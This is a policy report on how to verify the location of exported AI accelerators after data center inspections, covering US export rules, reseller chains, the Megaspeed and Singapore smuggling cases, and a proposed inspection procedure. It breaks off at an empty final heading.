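# Verifying Where AI Chips Are After a Data Center Inspection

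## How AI chips are sold abroad and who is supposed to know where they are

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known are the US company Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units). The United States restricts exports of the most capable chips, mainly to keep them out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Buyers in many other countries can get the chips on terms that forbid passing them on to China. Moving a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow is called diversion. One way to check for diversion is to visit the data center that bought the chips, but a visit shows only what was there that day, and the servers can be moved afterward.

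### Chips, servers and racks

Accelerators are rarely shipped or used individually. A manufacturer mounts several of them, commonly eight, in a server, a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Data centers keep servers in rows of racks, tall cabinets that supply power and cabling. Some of Nvidia's newer systems come as a complete rack, with 72 accelerators that work as one machine. Exporters therefore usually ship servers or racks, although a technician can take the chips out afterwards.

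Quantity matters because developers train large models on thousands of accelerators at once. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to US regulators and investors, describes systems that link tens of thousands of servers into one computer. BIS is also concerned about much smaller systems. Its May 2025 guidance, which the law firm Morgan Lewis summarizes in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), asked exporters to look harder at data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, since such a site may give access to enough chips to train AI models. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's H100 generation, which dates from 2022, draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. Ten megawatts can therefore power roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, and somewhat fewer after accounting for cooling.

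The research group Epoch AI has added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, the total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that converts different chips into the computing power of one H100). That is about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates China had imported legally or made domestically. Some of the allegations are false or overstated, and other cases never came to light, so the total is only a rough guide to scale. A few thousand missing chips would barely change it, but they would be enough to fill a data center of the size that BIS singles out.

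### What the export rules forbid

Since 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used export controls to limit the access of China and some other countries to advanced chips made with US inputs and technology (C4ADS, 2026). The rules, set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover both the chips and products that contain them, so a server with controlled accelerators is itself a controlled item.

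The EAR mostly work by permission. An exporter who wants to send a controlled chip to certain countries, or to certain companies anywhere, needs a license, which is BIS's authorization for an export, a re-export or another regulated activity. A license exception lets anyone who meets its stated conditions ship without applying. "Forbidden" therefore nearly always means "forbidden without a license", and a restricted chip in a Chinese data center is not necessarily contraband. By February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, BIS had moved from refusing licenses for certain chips to China to deciding case by case. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have also needed a license since November 19, 2026, with an exclusion for qualifying recipients that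 have a US headquarters or parent.

US export controls continue to apply after a chip's first export. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Either can require its own license. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes US officials' phrase "the law follows the goods" in its discussion of foreign resellers. Under the foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, even if those items have never been in the United States. Contractors in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so a chip can go from Taiwan to Singapore to Malaysia and remain subject to US law at every stop.

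BIS writes these rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations. Its officials, or other US officials on its behalf, also carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the declared user has an exported item and uses it for the declared purpose. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to secure an indictment and an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would make up the shortfall.

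### One chip and its five holders

An accelerator that takes the longest of the usual routes to a data center in Southeast Asia is sold four times. Nvidia sells it to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mounts it in a server and sells the server to a distributor. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, seldom deal with the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms around the world. A reseller then sells the server to the operator, the company that runs the data center. Many chips skip some of these steps, since a big customer can buy from a server builder or directly from Nvidia.

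Nvidia knows whom it billed for the first sale. It calls these buyers direct customers and those who buy through them indirect customers. It has much less information about the indirect customers. In its 2025 filing, Nvidia says it estimates its revenue from them using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, and warns that the actual figures may differ. One indirect customer accounted for an estimated 10% or more of the company's revenue that year. If Nvidia has to estimate its sales to a buyer of that size, it is unlikely to have a firm count for a small reseller's client.

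Every seller in the chain can identify its own buyer, but few know who buys next. Nvidia and the server builder know the least about what happens once a distributor sells to a reseller, because the trade then spreads from a handful of large companies to many small ones, and the original seller may have no contract with any of them. The reseller should know where it delivered the server, but it has no particular reason to know anything more after that, and the operator can move the machine without telling the reseller.

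An investigator could try to reconstruct a chip's route from documents such as the commercial invoice, the bill of lading that travels with a sea shipment, and the warehouse's receiving report. Avellar and Grunewald think doing this for every chip is infeasible, because each trail may run through several jurisdictions and many intermediaries, and a foreign reseller's records are hard to obtain without its government's help. Companies can also forge documents or obscure who owns them. Avellar and Grunewald judge that document checks alone work against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

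Official export records are also incomplete. A company that exports from the United States generally files the shipment details electronically before the goods leave, including the license number if it has one. Under BIS instructions, re-exporters and firms that export from abroad do not have to do this. The later legs of a chip's journey, where diversion is most likely, can therefore go unrecorded in the US filing system.

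### What a seller has to know

Some export rules impose strict liability, which means a company can violate them regardless of what it knew or intended. A company breaks these rules if it ships a controlled chip without the license required for the destination, or if it ships one without a license to a party on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties who need a license to be sent controlled goods.

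Avellar and Grunewald write that once a distributor or reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens next unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes actual knowledge, reason to know, and awareness of a high probability. BIS infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids them. The definition dates from 1996, but according to Morgan Lewis, the first settlement based on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability, was a $140 million one with an exporter in July 2025.

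In practice the standard works through red flags, circumstances that should make a seller suspect an improper destination, user or use. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance BIS lists, among others:

- a buyer with little or no business background
- a buyer who turns down routine installation or maintenance
- vague delivery dates
- a freight forwarding firm as the final destination.

A seller who encounters a red flag must inquire about it and then reassess the whole transaction based on the answers. If the concern remains, the seller must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A company cannot protect itself by staying ignorant, for instance by telling its salespeople to keep customers from discussing where the goods will go. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

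Two of the newer red flags apply directly to AI chips. One concerns orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and BIS lists advanced computing items among the goods for which a seller would typically have that information. Under a strict reading, this flag could cover many sales through distributors. The other, from the May 2025 guidance, applies when the receiving data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered. This is a sensible check because a buyer who plans to send the servers elsewhere does not need a building that can run them.

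If no red flag appears, the seller may take the customer's word and has no general duty to verify it. Most of these questions come up at the time of sale, so a buyer with a real data center and good answers can pass all of them and move the servers half a year later. The EAR still apply after the sale. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may sell, store, use, finance or service an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. A technician who gets a repair request from a country where the chip should not be has to take notice. But this rule also depends on knowledge, and it does not require anyone to count the machines.

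### Singapore, where the invoices went

Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, show how much billing and delivery locations can differ. Customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18% of the total, up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always went elsewhere. Since 2% of that year's $130.5 billion in revenue is $2.6 billion, at least $21 billion worth of goods invoiced in Singapore went to other countries.

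Multinational companies often run their purchasing through one office, and Nvidia disclosed the arrangement itself, so this does not show that anyone smuggled anything. But the figures worried people who suspected a route to China, and a criminal case soon gave them more reason for concern. NBC Miami's *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025) reports that Singapore authorities detained three people in early 2025 on charges of misrepresenting the final destination of US-made servers. A government minister said that Dell and Super Micro machines had gone on to Malaysia. Neither the invoice nor the first delivery address could show whether they stayed there.

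The Singapore line has since disappeared from the accounts. During fiscal 2026 Nvidia began to sort revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) gives the earlier years again on the new basis. The same $130.5 billion of fiscal 2025 sales then looks quite different:

| Location | By billing address | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
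| Singapore | $23.7 billion | no separate figure (under "Other") |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The change of method adds almost $8 billion to China's total. This doesn't prove diversion, since Nvidia could lawfully sell many products to Chinese companies. But it does mean that neither column shows where the hardware is, and Nvidia cautions that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location it counts by.

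BIS has license applications and export filings, which list quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a building holds today. The EAR also require companies to keep transaction records for five years, but not inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, a group of operators with a special status, must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. Even these logs are the operator's own account, and the operator is the party whose honesty is in doubt. For everyone else, the records date from around the time of delivery, so they can't show anyone outside the building whether the chips are still inside months later.

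## What the reported cases show: chips missing, never installed or found in China

Nobody outside a data center keeps a running count of its chips, so the public evidence on missing ones comes from journalists, customs data, police searches and a few prosecutions. Some of this evidence is weak because it rests on one anonymous official or has changed as people repeated it. The cases also differ in whether the chips ever reached the data center, which greatly affects what an inspector would have seen there.

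### The empty data center in Singapore

In one chip-smuggling story with no known primary record, inspectors visited a data center in Singapore and saw the chips they expected, and the building later turned out to be empty. The story would illustrate the weakness of one-off visits well, but no known court filing, government statement or first-hand news report names the data center or dates the visit.

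Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article about a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips, describes no inspection and no empty building, though it looks like a possible origin of the account. It mentions Singapore only to report that authorities there had charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Erich Grunewald, a researcher the article quotes on smuggling methods, describes a different method, in which a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then vanishes.

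The closest match with a source happened in Malaysia. The technology news site The Information reported that an electric appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100 chips each, for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the buyer set up a local shell company. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives the rest of the story from the same investigation, which drew on procurement documents and interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorized distributors. The broker gave the shell company a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center so that any Nvidia staff who came to inspect would find the chips there. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

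Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), quoting the investigation, also reports that the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure the customer had installed such costly equipment properly. The visit's stated purpose was therefore closer to customer service than to export enforcement. The removal came to light because people in the trade talked to a reporter, and no published account describes anyone returning to the data center and finding it empty.

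The Information later published a similar allegation about DeepSeek, based on six people who said the company was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. Dealers had sent the chips to data centers in countries that are allowed to buy them, then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the dealers took the servers apart after server companies had inspected and cleared them. The Decoder places the data centers in Southeast Asia and says the scheme relied on eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport than larger systems. None of the reports names a country. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

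The Diplomat's *Singapore’s Extra Large Order of Chips* (2025) reports that a data center that was actually in Singapore ordered $250 million worth of servers, which the vendor then shipped to an unauthorized third party. The account involves no inspector.

The Singapore claim may be a mix of these reports and perhaps parts of the Megaspeed case, since Megaspeed is a Singapore company whose chips Nvidia's staff went to look for in Malaysia. The Malaysian order is a better example of chips that left after a visit, though the account of it depends largely on anonymous interviews.

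### Megaspeed until the end of 2025

Megaspeed International rents out AI computing power, mostly from data centers in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business, 7Road International, and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia in less than three years. One of its customers is the Chinese technology company Alibaba. US controls at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that stayed outside China, so Megaspeed had a lawful reason to buy large numbers of them.

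Megaspeed's ownership is disputed. Nvidia has said that the company has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. C4ADS traced the company's ownership in corporate records and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

*Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (Cryptopolitan, 2025) summarizes Bloomberg's count of the company's imports, which comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. From its launch in 2023 through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a permit system for Southeast Asia was due to take effect, but the Trump administration scrapped it. An honest company would have had the same reason to hurry, and buying that fast leaves any company with far more equipment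 than it can install at once. For a while, nobody can tell from the boxes alone whether the chips are waiting to be installed or being diverted.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia added Megaspeed to a list of barred customers. Senator Mike Rounds gave these dates at a Senate hearing in December 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the senators that between those dates Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion. But he said some of the equipment was still in boxes, waiting to be installed, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the team look into some of the boxes. Huang said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments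 when he learned of this.

Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, still going to Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after the ban. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this finding from Bloomberg, along with Nvidia's statement that the ban covered all sales and shipments and still stands, except for spare parts that the Commerce Department has allowed. The records don't strictly contradict Nvidia's statement, because Nvidia sells mostly to server builders and a customs entry doesn't show when a chip left Nvidia or who sold it last. But if Nvidia did stop selling in June, the ban still didn't prevent Megaspeed from importing enough chips for about 240 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

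In the middle of the same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December Nvidia was more cautious, saying it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Its staff had also visited separate warehouses, and an Nvidia official said this confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the warehouses held enough chips to make up the difference.

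### How large the gap is

Nvidia's staff cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites, according to the passages Epoch AI quotes from Bloomberg's report. That leaves 50,000 of the 136,000 imported chips unaccounted for.

The staff also saw only a few thousand Blackwells, although more than half of the imports came from that line. These figures are consistent only if "more than half" refers to value. If more than half of the 136,000 chips had been Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 would have been other models, so the staff could not have cataloged 86,000 chips with only a few thousand Blackwells among them. Blackwells cost more, so they could account for more than half of the imports by value but less than half by number. Most of the missing 50,000 chips would then be Blackwells. Epoch AI interprets the reports the same way. Alternatively, the staff may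 have counted machines and multiplied to estimate the number of chips, in which case "equivalent to" 86,000 GPUs might include racks that nobody had opened.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. The import total runs through November 2025, so it probably includes the 17,544 GB300 chips that arrived that month. If those came after Nvidia's last visit, its staff could not have seen them, and about 32,500 chips remain unexplained. Some of those may have been in the warehouses. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI models the number of Megaspeed chips diverted to China as anything from zero to 50,000. The number assumed matters a good deal for estimates of total smuggling, because Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's tally of public allegations.

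Bloomberg found a second gap of the same size. Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, and it was 50,000 too low. The match may be a coincidence, since the other gap was in chips seen rather than chips sold, but it suggests how Nvidia could have made its November statement in good faith. If its staff visited with a list of roughly 86,000 chips and found roughly that many, every chip on the list was where it was supposed to be, and the list omitted the other 50,000. Inspectors can only check the chips they find against the number they expect, and Nvidia has to estimate much of what its indirect customers buy.

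Nvidia told Washington that its staff had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. The operators may have been wrong, Megaspeed may have rented the space under another company's name, or the visits may not have taken place as described. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said it followed all applicable rules, including US export controls. At the end of 2025, the Malaysian trade ministry saw no clear evidence of a violation. Singapore police had questioned the company's founder and released her, and the United States had not put Megaspeed on any restriction list.

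### A police search, a rack in Shanghai and a Senate hearing

Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing the company's chips. They found server racks but no GPUs. The racks looked as if nobody had ever unpacked or used them, which suggests that the chips were never in them. The search became public only in November, when Singapore's Straits Times reported it in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026).

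All of this comes from one senior Indonesian official who spoke anonymously. A police spokesman declined to comment on the chips, and the head of the criminal investigation department did not reply to the newspaper. It is also unclear where the police searched. The article calls the place an office, and the subsidiary works out of another company's office in South Jakarta, but it also rents space in a data center on an industrial estate outside the city. The absence of GPUs would mean much more if the police searched the data center, since an office would not normally hold them.

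The same official alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence that most of Megaspeed's operations are in Malaysia. The hardware could have passed through both countries, but nobody has published quantities or flight records to support the claim.

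By November 2026 Malaysia's position had changed. Its authorities opened an investigation into whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed announced an inventory audit to account for all restricted GPUs. The audit could settle more than the visits did if outsiders can check it against serial numbers and customs entries, rather than having to rely on Megaspeed's own account.

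The earlier evidence against Megaspeed was about chips that people could not find, but then one of the machines was found. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that traced a GB300 server rack in a Shanghai data center to the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte. The data center had links to a former Megaspeed executive. Three days later, Gigabyte said it was investigating whether this was the same rack it had shipped to a client in Malaysia in 2025 (AFP, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026).

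There had been earlier hints of a site near Shanghai. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a presentation in Mandarin about a very large computing cluster, giving its location only as "a specific area". Bloomberg's reporters then found a Chinese company that used the same branding and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a Shanghai site.

The rack is stronger evidence than a shortfall in a count, because a shortfall can have many causes and there are few lawful ways for a GB300 rack to reach Shanghai. It is still unproven that Gigabyte's Malaysian client was Megaspeed or a company acting for it, and that the rack went from that client to Shanghai. The rack's 72 chips are also about 0.4% of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025, so the find gives little indication of how many others took the same route. It was discovered in Shanghai, and no visit to a data center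 in Malaysia had revealed that a rack was missing.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, after his relationship with the same former executive had become a separate scandal. Although he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, he told the committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China."

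Huang was less definite about the visits. He said Nvidia's team had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He said he had learned of the sales stop only afterward. Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about it, and Huang said he did not know the details.

Nvidia has also given several accounts of its break with Megaspeed. In November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no. Around August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around the executive. Huang testified at the hearing that the reason was that a team had been unable to look into some of the boxes. Nvidia may have had more than one reason, and the accounts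 may refer to different moments. Still, by Huang's account the team's failed check came months before November 2025, when Nvidia assured the public that Megaspeed's chips were in place.

Huang said in a written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. The "knowledge" standard in the export rules is broader than belief because it includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. A customer's refusal to let its boxes be opened is close to a textbook red flag. Nvidia stopped shipments in response, which counts in its favor, but the refusal is also relevant to the chips it had already delivered.

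On the day of the hearing, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that the data center company DayOne had dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, after the United States put it on a trade blacklist. If Speedmatrix still has machines in DayOne's buildings, they will presumably have to move, and anyone who wants to count them will need to find their new location.

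### The Singapore prosecutions

Singapore's criminal cases are about what buyers told sellers and officials. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers carried out raids, and the next day prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), in which Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that no foreign government had asked for it. Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers involved to companies in Singapore, and the servers then went to Malaysia.

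He said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that he could not put it more strongly. Investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore could not see what happened outside its own borders, so it had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. When a reporter asked whether any of the chips had gone to DeepSeek, he declined to speculate. Fortune (2025) noted that the broadcaster CNA had reported such a link without disclosing how it knew. CNA also reported that, in one of the alleged lies, the Chinese defendant had named a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" as the end user.

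The servers in the case were worth more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. That total probably includes the $250 million order that The Diplomat describes. Epoch AI's table of allegations lists a $250 million entry and a $140 million entry under the name of one of the accused, which add up to $390 million. Epoch AI estimates that the two entries involve around 15,600 H100 chips in total.

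New charges followed in July 2026, for money laundering as well as fraud. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that they extended to four companies, over alleged false statements about end users to Asus, Dell and Super Micro. Police barred the sale of a house worth $42.4 million and seized about $700,000 in bank funds. OECD's *Singapore Seizes Luxury Home in AI Chip Smuggling Probe* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, says that police seized the house and that the defendants allegedly sent the servers to China. RANE is more cautious on both points and says only that the servers may contain controlled chips. The story of an empty data center in Singapore could have arisen through a few more retellings like the OECD summary.

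In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers. If each server held eight chips, that would be 7,336 accelerators, though again the servers are described only as ones that "may" contain Nvidia hardware.

The prosecutors don't have to show where any server ended up. A buyer who lies to Dell about the end user to obtain a shipment commits fraud whether the machines go to Shanghai or stay in Malaysia, so the cases could all end in convictions without establishing that any chip reached China. The reported charges don't depend on an inspection either, although the sellers were making some checks of their own. In December 2024, according to a report Fortune cites, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought.

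### Removed, never installed, never shown or not proven

The reported cases fall into four groups, depending on where the chips were when somebody came to look, or on whether anyone knows.

| Group | Reported cases | What a visitor finds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after a visit | 2,400 H100s in Malaysia; DeepSeek's Blackwells | Real chips, correctly installed | Anonymous interviews and some documents; Nvidia says it has no evidence of the DeepSeek scheme |
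| Never installed | Megaspeed's premises in Indonesia | Racks without chips | One anonymous official |
| Never shown | Megaspeed's closed boxes in Malaysia | Boxes with unknown contents | Huang's testimony |
| Not proven | The rest of Megaspeed's shortfall; the Shanghai rack's route; the Singapore servers | No reported visit, or an incomplete one | Customs data, criminal charges and one traced rack |

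When chips leave after a visit, the inspector has made no mistake, because every serial number matched, every machine ran and the report was accurate when it was written. In the Malaysian case, more time on site or a better-trained inspector would not have changed the result, because the broker had rented the space so that the chips would be there. Only evidence from a later date can reveal the removal. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that in the Super Micro case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Dummy servers also allegedly took the place of the real ones when inspectors came.

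It should be easier to detect that chips were never installed, because the evidence is in the room. But a visitor who counts racks instead of chips could miss it, since a row of empty racks can look from the aisle like a data center under construction. The Indonesian police apparently looked inside the racks. A seller's representative with a checklist of racks might have recorded the same room as a delivery awaiting installation, which would often be correct during a real construction project.

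An inspection that leaves boxes closed is incomplete. The inspector can count only what is visible, so the result depends on how the report treats the rest. Nvidia's team found no evidence of diversion in what it saw, but readers can easily mistake that for a finding about the whole inventory. If the team had listed each unopened box as unverified, it would have been much harder to claim in November 2025 that the chips were in place.

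The unproven cases carry the opposite risk, that an inspector will report diversion where there is none. A gap between imports and inventory can come from late deliveries, a second warehouse or an incomplete sales list, and all three may have contributed to Megaspeed's gap of 50,000 chips. Inspectors who report every gap as smuggling will accuse some honest operators, but proof that the chips are in China may take a long time to emerge. In the Megaspeed case, more than a year passed between the first Commerce Department inquiry and the report of the rack in Shanghai.

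## How an on-site inspection works and how it has been deceived

Avellar and Grunewald propose a four-step procedure for inspecting a data center: the inspector reviews documents, checks the hardware, collects photographs and other evidence, and writes a report. Either BIS or an auditor it accredits could carry out the inspection. Actual visits may leave out parts of this procedure, but it gives a good idea of what a careful inspector would do.

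### One inspection, step by step

Suppose an operator in Malaysia has bought 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each. Before the visit, the operator sends the inspector:

- the export license
- the end-use statement, which declares what the servers are for
- an inventory list with serial numbers
- a floor plan or a map of the racks
- shipping and receiving logs that show the servers arrived
- the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspector.

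The inspector can find some problems without leaving the office. If the rack map has room for only 600 of the 1,000 servers, the operator has to explain where the other 400 are. The logs may show deliveries to a warehouse at a different address, which the inspector will also need to visit.

At the data center, the inspector counts the machines and compares the total with the number reported to BIS. Comparing serial numbers takes longer and could mean opening every server to check all 8,000 accelerators, so the inspector checks a random sample. The inspector should choose the sample, preferably on the spot, because an operator who knew the selection in advance would only need to prepare those machines. The operator's equipment database should list the same serial numbers in the same racks.

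The label on the outside of a server identifies the server, but the accelerators inside have their own identifying numbers. An inspector who reads only the outer labels has not checked which chips are inside.

During the visit, the inspector takes photographs that record the time and place, along with screenshots of the matching inventory records. A second inspector can later compare the same racks with the pictures. This file also makes it harder to revise the account of what the inspector found. Nvidia's description of what its staff had confirmed at Megaspeed became more cautious within a month, and outsiders had no such file to check it against.

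The final report gives the number of chips the inspector verified and their serial numbers. It also includes any discrepancies, the operator's explanations or proposed corrections, and a recommendation on whether to investigate further. BIS can use the report to plan the next visit or decide whether to renew a license.

### Why the inspector needs a separate list

The operator supplies the inventory list, so a dishonest operator can leave servers off it. If it has sent 300 of its 1,000 servers to China, it can list only the remaining 700, and the inspector will find every one of them in place. To notice the missing 300, the inspector needs a record from someone else that shows 1,000.

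BIS's license applications and export filings can show only how many servers were delivered. If the operator received 600 servers in January and 400 in June, the filings add up to 1,000, whether the operator later moved 200 lawfully to a second site or sold them to a smuggler. An inspector who finds 800 servers can't tell from the filings which happened.

Ordinary repairs complicate the comparison too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, an operator with 8,000 accelerators would replace about 36 a year. After a year, the total would be the same, but about 36 serial numbers would no longer match the original list. An honest operator should have repair records for them.

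The best record would be a running inventory of every arrival, removal and replacement, with copies held outside the company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the logging requirement for Data Center Validated End Users to other operators. The operator would still write the log, but it would have to submit its entries before knowing when an inspector would come or what they would check.

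A visit can be useful even without a good list. If an inspector knows roughly how many chips a company has bought, and its only building is far too small to hold them, a violation is likely enough to justify an investigation. This works only for large discrepancies, so an inspector would not notice 50 missing servers this way.

### Officials, sellers and hired auditors

An inspection of the same server room can have quite different results depending on who does it. Visitors differ mainly in how they get in, what they can compare the machines with, and what they can do if something is wrong.

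| | BIS end-use check | Seller's visit | Hired auditor's visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Consent of the operator, and usually of the host government | Sales or service contract, or the customer's goodwill | Contract with the company that ordered the audit |
| Records | License applications and export filings | Its own sales records and serial numbers | Whatever the client and the operator provide |
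| Powers | Can restrict future exports and impose penalties | Can stop shipments and support | Can report what it found |
| Motive | Enforcing the rules | Obeying the law, but also keeping a customer | Doing the job properly, but also being hired again |

BIS can do an end-use check before it grants a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, when the check is called a post-shipment verification. US officials have no police powers in other countries, so they can't force their way into a warehouse in Malaysia, for example. But a company that refuses a visit may find it much harder to buy American technology afterward.

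The main limit on BIS is capacity. The $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would have to fund the whole agency, including the staff who write rules and process license applications. In fiscal 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide and had around ten export control officers posted abroad, though other US officials carried out some of the checks. Both numbers may have risen since. The checks cover every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some of them can have involved AI chips.

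One large buyer could use up much of this capacity. At five minutes per server, one person would need about four working weeks to read the labels on 2,000 servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but recommend them for high-risk exports rather than routine use, because they take so much labor.

A seller has some advantages over an official. It knows what its products look like inside, has their serial numbers, and can refuse the next order without asking a court or a foreign government. Sellers do sometimes turn suspicious buyers away. After US prosecutors charged three people in a separate case over a planned shipment through Thailand, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. But Nvidia was describing its own checks, and a seller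 that finds diversion loses a customer. Its compliance staff may also have to overrule more senior colleagues who want the sale.

An independent auditor could avoid part of this conflict, depending on who chooses and pays the firm. BIS does not currently accredit export auditors. Avellar and Grunewald think an accreditation system would help BIS cover more sites than its own staff can visit. Accreditation would presumably also give auditors a reason to be strict, since they could lose it for approving a fake inventory. Without accreditation or a similar system, an operator can look for an auditor who won't ask to open the boxes.

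### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

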